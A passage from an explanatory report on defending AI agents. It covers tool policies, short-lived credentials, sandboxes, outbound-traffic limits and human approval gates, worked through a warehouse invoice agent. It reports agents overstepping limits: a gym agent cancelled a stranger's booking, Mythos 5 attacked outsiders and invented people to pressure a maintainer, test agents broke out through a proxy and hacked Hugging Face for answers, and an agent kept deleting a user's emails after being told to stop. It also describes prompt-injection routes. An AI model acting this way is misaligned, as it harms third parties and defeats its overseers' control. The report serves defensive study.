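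The gym-booking case mentioned earlier is real and dates from August 2026. Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) describes how an Australian named Andrew used an agent called OpenClaw to book gym classes. The agent found that it could book several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. To find out, the agent cancelled the first person's place on the list, and the booking system let it. Andrew asked the agent to put the person back, but it could not, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the case Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

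Andrew had asked a question, and the agent treated it as permission to experiment on a stranger. In a notice the day after the story broke, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) classed this as specification gaming, in which an agent reaches its objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) blames the agent's permissions, which covered which function of the booking system it could call but not whose reservation it could change.

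The booking system should have checked that the reservation belonged to Andrew before cancelling it, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises online services to authenticate users properly. Andrew's own software could also have prevented the cancellation by refusing to cancel anyone else's reservation. That rule is straightforward to enforce if the agent has a cancellation tool whose arguments identify the reservation, but much harder if the agent has a general tool for sending web requests, because the software would first have to identify which requests are cancellations.

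The warehouse could face the same problem if its agent had a login to a supplier's ordering website. If someone asked the agent whether a delivery could come sooner, it might find that it could cancel another customer's order.

### A separate identity and short-lived credentials

The warehouse agent still has a single login with every permission. If someone steals that login, or a bug lets a call bypass the harness, the policy no longer limits the damage. Narrower credentials would still limit it, because the payment service and the mailbox check them independently.

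The agent first needs its own identity, so that the firm can tell its actions from the clerk's and cut off its access without locking the clerk out. In the chain of credentials OpenAI then describes, the clerk's request prompts the system to issue a task token that links the agent to the clerk and to a permitted purpose. The harness exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works for one service and one type of action. To pay the week's invoices, the agent might get a ten-minute credential for the payment service. A credential manager keeps the longer-lived secrets and supplies what each call needs outside the model's context, so the model cannot reveal them even if an email instructs it to.

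Much of this can use OAuth, the common standard for letting one application act in another on a user's behalf. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists OAuth extensions that restrict a token to one service, exchange one token for another and carry structured details of what the user authorised.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that ordinary OAuth permissions are too broad for an agent. They authorise a type of operation, such as making payments, rather than the particular payment the user's task requires, so every payment made with the same token looks equally authorised to the bank. The paper proposes a replacement called PAUTH, which authorises the specific operations that the task implies. In the paper's tests on AgentDojo and with OpenClaw, PAUTH allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call.

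*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) limits each credential almost to a single call. In its sample banking policy, a credential for sending money works once and expires after 30 seconds. To get it, the agent must already hold a valid credential for checking the balance. The agent can pass the credential to another agent in the same session, but cannot add uses or extend its life. Issuing or verifying a credential takes less than a fifth of a millisecond, too little delay to justify skipping the check.

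Permissions also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against checking them only when the agent starts. In one of their scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling component, and a customer-support agent keeps using saved approvals for sensitive account functions that should need a new check each time.

The warehouse's accounts team might suspend a supplier at 10:00 after learning that someone has broken into the supplier's mailbox. An approval saved at 9:00 would still let the agent pay that supplier. A fresh check at 10:10 would stop the payment if the policy looks up the supplier's current status. The sample policy above does not, so it needs another FORBID rule for suspended suppliers.

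### Tools that mislead or change

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface that gives the model a description of each tool. The model chooses tools partly from these descriptions, so a tool's maker can influence the choice. The six agencies warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers may publish malicious tools under names similar to real ones. They recommend a standard format for descriptions, without persuasive language.

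Shi and colleagues' results show that malicious tools are hard to catch when they resemble legitimate ones. On the ASB benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In most of the attacks that still worked, the malicious tool closely resembled a legitimate tool in name and description and seemed relevant to the task. The researchers doubt that even a person could tell the two apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, no attacks succeeded.

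This supports keeping a list of vetted tools, which the six agencies also recommend. The list should specify versions, because a tool can change after the firm has approved it. OpenAI gives the example of an update that lets a read-only connector write data. OpenAI advises keeping new actions switched off until the connector's owner in the firm has reviewed them.

With version pinning, the harness loads only the exact version of a tool that the firm has reviewed. This works well for software that the firm installs itself, although someone has to review updates promptly or the pinned version will miss security fixes. A remote tool is harder to pin because it runs on another company's server. The harness can store a copy of the tool's name, description and arguments and block the tool if any of them change, but the other company can still change the tool's code without changing the description.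 For remote tools, the firm therefore depends more on narrow credentials and on limiting the data it sends.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Several teams have tested policy enforcement on AgentDojo. The last column gives the drop in completed tasks when there was no attack.

| Tested by | Defence | Agent's model | Attack success without defence | Attack success with defence | Drop in tasks completed |
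|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | 3.1 points |
| Yu and colleagues | Progent | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% | 5.6% | 16.7 points |
| Yu and colleagues | NOMOS | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% | 0% | 8.3 points |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | Progent | GPT-4o | 45.6% | About 5% | 13.4 points |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | AGENTCAP | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
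| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | AGENTCAP | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |

All three systems stopped most attacks, but Progent did worse when other teams ran it. Yu and colleagues used a weaker model, which could explain part of the difference, and tested only AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. The other rerun used GPT-4o, as Shi and colleagues did, so the model cannot explain its worse result. Both teams were comparing Progent with their own systems, so they had less reason to make it perform well. Even so, a firm would be unwise to plan on losing only three points.

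Progent did badly in the banking test when the user's request left out the payee. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks came from two tasks, one of which was to pay a bill "like last month". Progent uses a language model to write a policy from each request, so the policy could not specify an account number missing from the request. A clerk who asks the agent to pay this week's invoices also leaves out the account numbers.

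NOMOS takes its rules from the organisation's standing policy. One rule allowed payments only to payees named by the user or already in the transaction history. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked a genuine bill payment to a new payee. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made the payment the attacker had asked for but sent it to a payee already in the history, which the rule permits.

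Some of AGENTCAP's remaining failures with GPT-4o came from gaps in the policy, such as tool arguments that no rule restricted. Others needed no tool call, because the attacker only wanted the agent to say something. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once and did not include attackers who adapt to the defence, so the 0% result with GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that AGENTCAP would stop a determined attacker.

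### Letting models write the policy

The main objection to tool policies is that people have to write them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on the policies being correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. A general-purpose assistant might also need different rules for every request.

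Progent has a model draft the policy before the agent reads any outside text. On AgentDojo, this first draft alone cut attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes, which are riskier because an attacker's text may have influenced them. An SMT solver, a program that can prove whether any input satisfies a set of conditions, therefore compares the old and new policies. The new policy takes effect automatically if it would allow no call that the old one refused, and otherwise needs approval.

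Only 6% of the changes needed approval. The attack success rate was 1.0% when the system approved all of them automatically and 0% when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. The solver can show that a change gives the agent more access, but it cannot determine whether the task justifies that access.

Yu and colleagues had a model translate a company's written policy into rules once, before deployment, and found that many of the draft rules could not work. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. One draft rule, based on the instruction "authenticate the user before any action", blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools needed for logging in. Other drafts depended on arguments that the tool did not have.

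These checks need only the rules and a description of the tools, but they miss rules that work as written and still block calls that should go through. To find those rules, Yu and colleagues ran the rules against records of earlier conversations. In a development test, one rule would have blocked 95.9% of a tool's calls in conversations where the agent had completed its task. The warehouse could likewise test its policy on a month of past payments before switching it on.

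*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to search for any situation in which a drafted policy would break a fixed security requirement. If the solver finds one, a language model revises the draft, and administrators confirm the final version. This can prove that the rules meet the requirements, but it can't guarantee that the facts the rules are applied to are correct. A language model supplies some of those facts while the agent runs, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and may get them wrong.

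### Harmful combinations of permitted calls

A policy that checks each call separately can permit two calls that are harmful together. Under the sample policy, for example, the agent could look up one supplier's prices and email them to another.

AGENTCAP lets a policy forbid an agent from holding certain permissions in the same session, and a separate program checks for dangerous pairs before deployment. For a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the program checked all 28 pairs and found none that combined access to sensitive data with a way to send it out. It also found two contradictory rules that prevented the agent from ever deleting a customer. The warehouse's six tools make only 15 pairs, which a person could check in an afternoon.

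A drawback of checking permissions in pairs is that AGENTCAP turns a ban on combining three permissions into a ban on combining any two of them. A rule against combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication would therefore stop an agent from having even two of the three.

A policy can also restrict the order of tool calls. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a Google system in which a model writes such a policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions. It can then send money only to a sender on that list, and only the amount received from that sender.

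Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then looking for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is harsher than the usual test because the model's own resistance to attacks doesn't count. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies blocked 93–95% of attacks, while simple lists of allowed tools blocked 83–87%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks where the attacks use tools the task itself needs, Sapien blocked 64.6% and the lists 32.4%.

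Model-written policies can therefore prevent many harmful combinations, although more than a third of the Toolathlon attacks remained possible. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from rules about order, because the simple lists also lacked limits on arguments. Sapien relies on tools behaving as documented, so a misleading description could lead to a bad policy.

With a policy, the agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without one, depending on the model. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mostly because of the time spent writing the policy.

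More than four-fifths of the attacks that Sapien failed to block depended on the meaning of content, usually content the agent wrote. The warehouse's policy can ensure that an email goes to the right supplier, but it cannot detect whether the agent has used the email to agree to a price increase that nobody at the firm has accepted.

The objection that policies take too much work to write and review is weak for the warehouse agent. It does the same few jobs every day, so its policy fits on a page and a manager can read it. The objection is stronger for an assistant with hundreds of tools, because a model will have to draft most of the rules and people will review only some of them.

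Tools that can do almost anything are a problem in either case. OpenAI warns that an agent with a command line and unrestricted internet access can bypass higher-level controls. If the warehouse gave its agent a command line to tidy up invoice files, the agent might be able to contact the payment service without using the payment tool, and the harness would not check the payment against the policy.

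## Sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic

A sandbox closes that route by enforcing limits on what code run by the agent can read, change and connect to. If the warehouse's command line runs in a sandbox with no network connection, a command to contact the payment service fails, even though it was not checked against any tool policy.

### What the boundary limits

A program normally has the rights of whoever starts it. If the agent runs commands on a clerk's computer, those commands can open the clerk's documents, read saved passwords and connect to any website. In a sandbox, the same commands can read only certain folders and change only some of those. They get a fixed share of memory and processor time, and they can't interfere with programs outside the sandbox, where passwords and keys are also kept.

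Each task can also start from a fresh copy of the files. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how agents are built, points out that this makes failures easier to diagnose and reverse.

The usual way to limit outgoing traffic is to send every connection through a proxy, a program that compares the destination with an allow-list and refuses anything not on it. A deny-list is much weaker, for the same reason that a tool policy should refuse calls by default. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including one that tested 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of those lists could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. A list of forbidden websites has the same weakness as a list of forbidden commands.

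The boundary surrounds only the code that the agent runs, so it has no effect on a false invoice paid through the payment tool.

### Three places to put it

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation in each of its three main agent products.

| | Container on Anthropic's servers (claude.ai) | Operating-system sandbox on the user's machine (Claude Code) | Virtual machine on the user's machine (Claude Cowork) |
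|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The user's computer, Anthropic's own systems and other customers | Files outside the project folder, from changes; the network, which is off by default | Everything on the computer outside the folders the user shares |
| What it costs | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files | Little delay, but the user must understand the commands that need approval | Starting a whole virtual machine; security software can't see inside |
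| What remains exposed | Files in the session and any services the user connects | The project folder, and other files the agent can read | The shared folders and any services the user connects |

A container separates a group of programs from the rest of a computer, but it normally shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the software that manages containers can let code escape. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw, since patched, that let a specially made container reach the host computer's files. Anthropic runs its containers under gVisor, which puts an extra layer between the code and the kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that takes over the whole virtual machine still has to get through the software that runs it to reach the host.

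The sandbox in Claude Code is lighter, and it lets the agent work with far fewer approval prompts. But a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command. Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command without the sandbox. The first version of Claude Cowork had no such process, so nothing in it could exempt a command from the sandbox.

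That version also stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, because the whole agent ran inside it. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside the virtual machine but kept the code that the agent executes inside, a change it says had little effect on security. It also moved out the tool connectors that users install on their own computers. The virtual machine no longer isolates those connectors, so a firm has to trust each one as it would any other program.

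Anthropic advises matching the isolation to the user's ability to supervise the agent. A developer can usually tell what a command will do, but a warehouse clerk probably can't, so the clerk needs a boundary that doesn't rely on them to approve exceptions.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found that OpenAI's Codex CLI also uses operating-system sandboxes, but it found no common standard among agents that work without containers.

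### When the user gives the instruction

In May 2026 Anthropic published accounts of several failures of its own containment. In one, the February phishing exercise mentioned earlier, a tricked employee gave Claude Code a request that included reading the employee's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside address. Claude Code carried out the request in 24 of 25 runs.

The model's safeguards had little to detect because the instruction came from the user, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same script. Either a sandbox that hid the credentials or a network filter that blocked the outside address would have stopped the theft, because both work regardless of who gives the instruction.

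After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt in the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat. The team then added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### An allow-list entry opens everything at that address

In another failure, the network filter worked as designed. It allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service because Claude Cowork has to contact it. A researcher outside the company showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get the agent to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter let the files through because they were going to an approved address.

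Anthropic now thinks of each entry on the allow-list as permission to use every function available at that address, where before it had thought of the entries as safe places. Its fix was a proxy that also checks whose account a request uses and passes only requests that carry the session's own token.

The warehouse could make the same mistake with an ordinary file-sharing site. If the firm approved the site because one supplier posts its catalogue there, the agent could also upload every supplier's prices to a stranger's account. The firm would need to allow only downloads from that supplier's folder.

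An approved connection can also have bugs. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes how agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems got onto the internet in spring 2026. They found previously unknown flaws in their only approved connection, a proxy for downloading software packages. They later broke into another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to a test.

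Anthropic concludes from its own failures that firms should be most wary of the parts they build themselves, because its custom proxy failed while its standard components worked. The OpenAI case fits that conclusion less well, since the proxy that failed there was Artifactory, an existing product. In both cases, the data or the agents left through the one opening the operator had made on purpose, so operators have good reason to make few openings and inspect each one closely.

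### Settings that ran before the user agreed

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways to run code before the user had answered. In the simplest case, an attacker could put a command in the folder's settings, which Claude Code read as it started up. Anyone who downloaded the project and opened it in Claude Code to review it would have run the command.

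Anthropic's software now waits for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything from the folder. Rashidi found two flaws of this kind listed in the US government's vulnerability database, with severity scores of 8.8 and 7.5 out of 10. One could leak the user's Anthropic keys. Both have been patched.

Even a sound boundary leaves a gap if it starts too late. In the warehouse, the harness might open each attachment to make a preview before passing it to the sandbox. A malicious attachment would do its damage during the preview.

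### The AISI test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which seven models tried, across 122 runs, to find protected data in simulated networks. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking.

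In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it thinks several cases came close to causing harm because prevention depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

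No agent tried to break out of the sandbox. The virtual machines protected AISI's systems, but there was no protection for anyone else. An operator that sees isolation only as a way to protect its own files could easily leave the same gap.

The figure of nine runs in 43 does not predict how often an ordinary firm's invoice agent would behave this way. The task was hacking, the classifiers were off, and faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI says that this combination does not reflect how the public gets these models, and that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

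But each condition can occur outside a test. Many firms could give an agent unrestricted internet access simply by setting no limits. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 to invited security teams without the classifiers built into its public version, Fable 5. Classifiers trained to recognise hacking might also miss an agent that misleads a supplier or cancels a stranger's order. And the agents sometimes misbehaved even when their instructions were correct, so faulty instructions don't fully explain the result.

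AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and a later experiment gives reason to doubt that a clear instruction would be enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the serious case in a simulation, adding notes to the agent's summary of its earlier work. Mythos 5 attacked in every sample when 16 edits indicated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples when the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". An operator would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where it might work better, but a network block would not depend on the model obeying an instruction.

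Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six ranged from 0% to 8%. The GPT-6 Astra figure is hard to interpret because its reasoning included the claim that the tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs. Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. A firm therefore can't assume that a newer model makes a boundary unnecessary.

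AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident. By October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests before July, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says it no longer is.

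### What incidents can and can't establish

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents of 2026 involved different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI opened the connection deliberately. People often discuss all of these as escapes, but only the OpenAI case provides much evidence of how strong a working boundary is.

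An operator can wrongly believe that an agent is cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth, which it discovered in August while preparing files for an outside reviewer. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

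These counts are almost no help in estimating how often an ordinary agent would misuse an open connection. The two rates, nine runs in 43 and three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, differ by a factor of thousands. Both come from hacking tests, but the tests used different models, tasks and ways of counting.

If a sandbox has no network connection, code inside it can't send a password to a website, and nobody needs a trial to show that. But it takes evidence to know whether real sandboxes enforce the limits their operators think they do, and how often they fail under attack.

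Few controlled comparisons address that point. Rashidi's review includes five papers that propose isolation systems and six on access control, but none compares the two approaches on a shared benchmark. Only one of the review's 39 papers is mainly about outgoing traffic. Anthropic repeated its phishing prompt 25 times but reports no matching runs with the network blocked, although that comparison would have been simple to make.

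Some indirect evidence suggests that network limits work. When Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to complete an attack in the 100 simulated tasks, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as a blocked email connection, rather than the harm they might do. This also suggests that the models would have gone further if they had met fewer obstacles. However, the obstacles were simulated, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

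Other evidence shows that barriers can break. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, contestants demonstrated flaws in three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only manipulated the model, so each winning entry had to cross a security boundary. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had set its strongest models to attack an offline environment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026) is therefore out of date in stating that no escape attempt had succeeded against a properly hardened environment.

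OpenAI stresses that its research setting differs from customers' use of released models. An agent that sorts invoices has far less time, computing power and reason to look for an unknown flaw. For a firm like the warehouse, the more likely failures are an open connection nobody noticed and an approved address that lets the agent do more than it should.

The incidents are therefore a good reason to have a boundary and to check its openings. But the firm can't learn from them whether a virtual machine would prevent more losses than a container, or how many losses either would prevent.

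### A minimum for the warehouse

The warehouse agent needs to run very little code of its own. That code opens attachments, extracts figures and renames files, none of which requires the internet. The harness needs network connections because it runs the six tools. This suggests two separate environments, shown here in an invented notation.

```
SANDBOX for invoice files    (new for each batch, then deleted)
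  read          this batch of attachments
  write         one output folder
  network       none
  credentials   none
  privileges    ordinary user, system files read-only
  limits        2 GB of memory, 10 minutes

HARNESS                      (on a separate machine)
  connect to    mail server, records database, payment service,
                robot dispatcher, model provider
  all others    refuse
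```

Most of the sandbox settings match the advice in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which also recommends a filter on system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. A malicious attachment couldn't reach last month's invoices, the payment service or the firm's passwords, but it could still corrupt the figures for its own batch. The harness should therefore treat the output as no more trustworthy than the email it came from.

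Each of the harness's five connections needs its own limits, for the reason Anthropic discovered. The proxy should accept requests to the model provider only if they use the firm's own account. The mail server will deliver to any address, so the tool policy has to restrict recipients. The payment service should accept connections only from the harness, which gives the firm a second barrier if someone later connects the sandbox to the network by mistake.

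The choice between a container and a virtual machine matters less if the computer holds nothing else of value. A small firm could reasonably use a container on a dedicated machine. If the agent shares a computer with payroll or customer files, a virtual machine is worth the slower start.

The firm should then test the boundary from the inside. A short program in the sandbox can try to open an outside website, contact the payment service and read a file in another folder, and all three attempts should fail. The test takes seconds, and the firm can run it before launch and after every configuration change. A test like this would probably have revealed the open connection behind Anthropic's four incidents.

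The main drawback is that the agent can't follow links. Some suppliers send a link to a web portal instead of attaching the invoice, and a clerk would have to download those invoices by hand. If one supplier does this often enough to be a nuisance, the firm can add that portal to the harness's list after checking what else an account there can do.

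## Human approval of consequential actions

With an approval gate, the harness holds a tool call, shows a person what the call will do, and runs it only if the person agrees. The delay gives a clerk time to phone a supplier and confirm that a change of bank details is genuine, which a sandbox can't check.

### What happens at the gate

Suppose a clerk has asked the agent to update supplier records, and the agent tries to enter the packaging supplier's new account number. The policy marks this call ASK, so the harness takes four steps:

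1. It saves the exact call, with all its arguments, where the agent can't change it.
2. It builds a prompt from the saved call and the firm's own records.
3. It sends the prompt through a channel the agent can't write to, such as an app on the clerk's phone.
4. If the clerk approves in time, it runs the saved call once.

The prompt might look like this:

```
CHANGE BANK ACCOUNT?                          expires 15:30

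  Supplier      Packaging supplier
  Old account   ending 2098, used for 31 payments
  New account   ending 4471, never used
  Source        email received today at 09:12
  Phone check   none recorded
  Effect        next payment (€18,400) goes to the new account
  Undo          the record, yes; a payment already sent, perhaps not

  Agent's explanation (unchecked): "Supplier has changed banks."
```

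Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, explain what goes wrong without these steps. If the agent writes the approval prompt, the person approves a description that may leave something out. If the agent can write to the channel where the answer arrives, it can supply the answer itself. If the approval covers a whole session, the call that runs may not be the one the person saw. European payment rules already address this last problem for human payers by invalidating the approval code if the amount or the payee changes.

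Many products don't yet meet this standard. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents. In four of the eight they could check for this, the call could still be changed after a person had approved it. A firm can test its own system by approving a payment, then changing the amount and seeing whether the payment still goes through.

In another test, 15 language models acted as the approver. They caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's own description and 98% when they saw a card built from the actual call. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The result shows how much an agent's description can hide, but because no people took part, it doesn't show how often a human approver would notice.

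### Free, gated and forbidden actions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. In the warehouse example, the firm would ask how much harm a wrong action would do, how often the agent is likely to take one, and whether the firm could undo it in time. An action is more likely to go wrong if outside text can influence it.

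| Action | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, look up records | Free | Nothing to undo while the data stays inside |
| Pay up to €5,000 against a purchase order | Free, within the daily limit | Small loss, and the account is already verified |
| Send a standard email to a supplier | Free | The firm wrote the text |
| Send the robot to a shelf on an open order | Free | A clerk at a desk can't see the aisle, so the robot needs its own stop |
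| Send an email in the agent's own words | Gated | It might accept a price or a contract |
| Pay between €5,000 and €20,000 | Gated | Larger loss, and a recall may fail |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Gated | Outside text often prompts it, and later payments depend on it |
| Pay more than €20,000 | Forbidden | The agent's job doesn't require it |
| Change its own permissions or this list | Forbidden | It could remove every other limit |
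| Delete logs | Forbidden | The agent has no reason to |

The agencies propose holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. If an agent never needs to delete logs, blocking all such requests is simpler and prevents a reviewer from approving one by mistake.

Some products also have an option between asking for approval and refusing to act. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

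Sorting actions by reversibility can greatly reduce the number of approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. A language model made that estimate, and about half the calls were for software engineering. A firm whose agent sends payments and email would have a larger share of irreversible calls.

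The six agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. An agent that misunderstands a situation is likely to misjudge the risk too. For example, if it mistakes a shared database for a test copy, it will treat deleting the data as harmless and not request approval.

Telling an agent to check before acting is not enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

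An agent's own questions are still useful. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The operator can let the agent add pauses, as long as it can't remove any.

### What approval rates show

Claude Code originally asked permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

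Experienced users of Claude Code check fewer steps in advance. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work well for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but it is much less useful for a payment or an email, because the interruption may come too late.

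A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one in 1,000 proposed actions is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they don't approve everything, though a plan gives them more to disagree with and many of those rejections may be about taste rather than danger.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar ambiguity in people's reviews of code written by agents. Over time, reviewers approved more and wrote 28% fewer comments. They might have learned that the code was good, faced a growing backlog, or stopped looking closely. The paper favours the last explanation because reviewers who had only gained trust should have kept inspecting the code just as thoroughly. But it can't rule out that some of the reduced effort was reasonable.

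### Planting a harmful request

To tell whether people approve requests out of trust or inattention, researchers need to plant a request they know is harmful. A research vendor working for Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

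Fatigue explains only part of this result, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the study may understate how careful people are with their own files. Anthropic also used the result to justify making automated review the default.

Other experiments found much higher catch rates. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues compared four designs of approval prompt in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), giving 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful.

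| Study | Prompt | Harmful requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ordinary | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | Plain description of each action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Ordinary | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Shows the combined consequences | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The tasks and participants differed, but the frequency of harmful requests probably matters too. Someone who sees one every few minutes has good reason to keep checking. A warehouse clerk might approve requests for months without seeing a fraudulent one, a situation closer to Anthropic's test.

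Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found signs that alertness fades quickly. They had 36 people program with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a "silent defect", an error that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. They fixed 12 of the 24 that came straight after a visible failure but only 1 of the 11 that came after an intervening correct task, though these numbers are small. When participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time, so asking approvers whether they feel sure is not a useful check.

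Research on older kinds of automation anticipated much of this. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", in which automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need to step in. Later studies found that people monitor reliable machines less closely and may show automation bias, accepting a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds anchoring, the tendency to agree with a decision seen before forming one's own. An approval prompt encourages anchoring because it starts with the agent's proposed action.

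Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people much more careful about approvals. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security incident or bad practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, so it doesn't seem to be just a result of heavy users hearing of more incidents and approving more. A fraud-awareness course for the warehouse's clerks would therefore be a poor substitute for a better approval gate.

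### A small model of the catch rate

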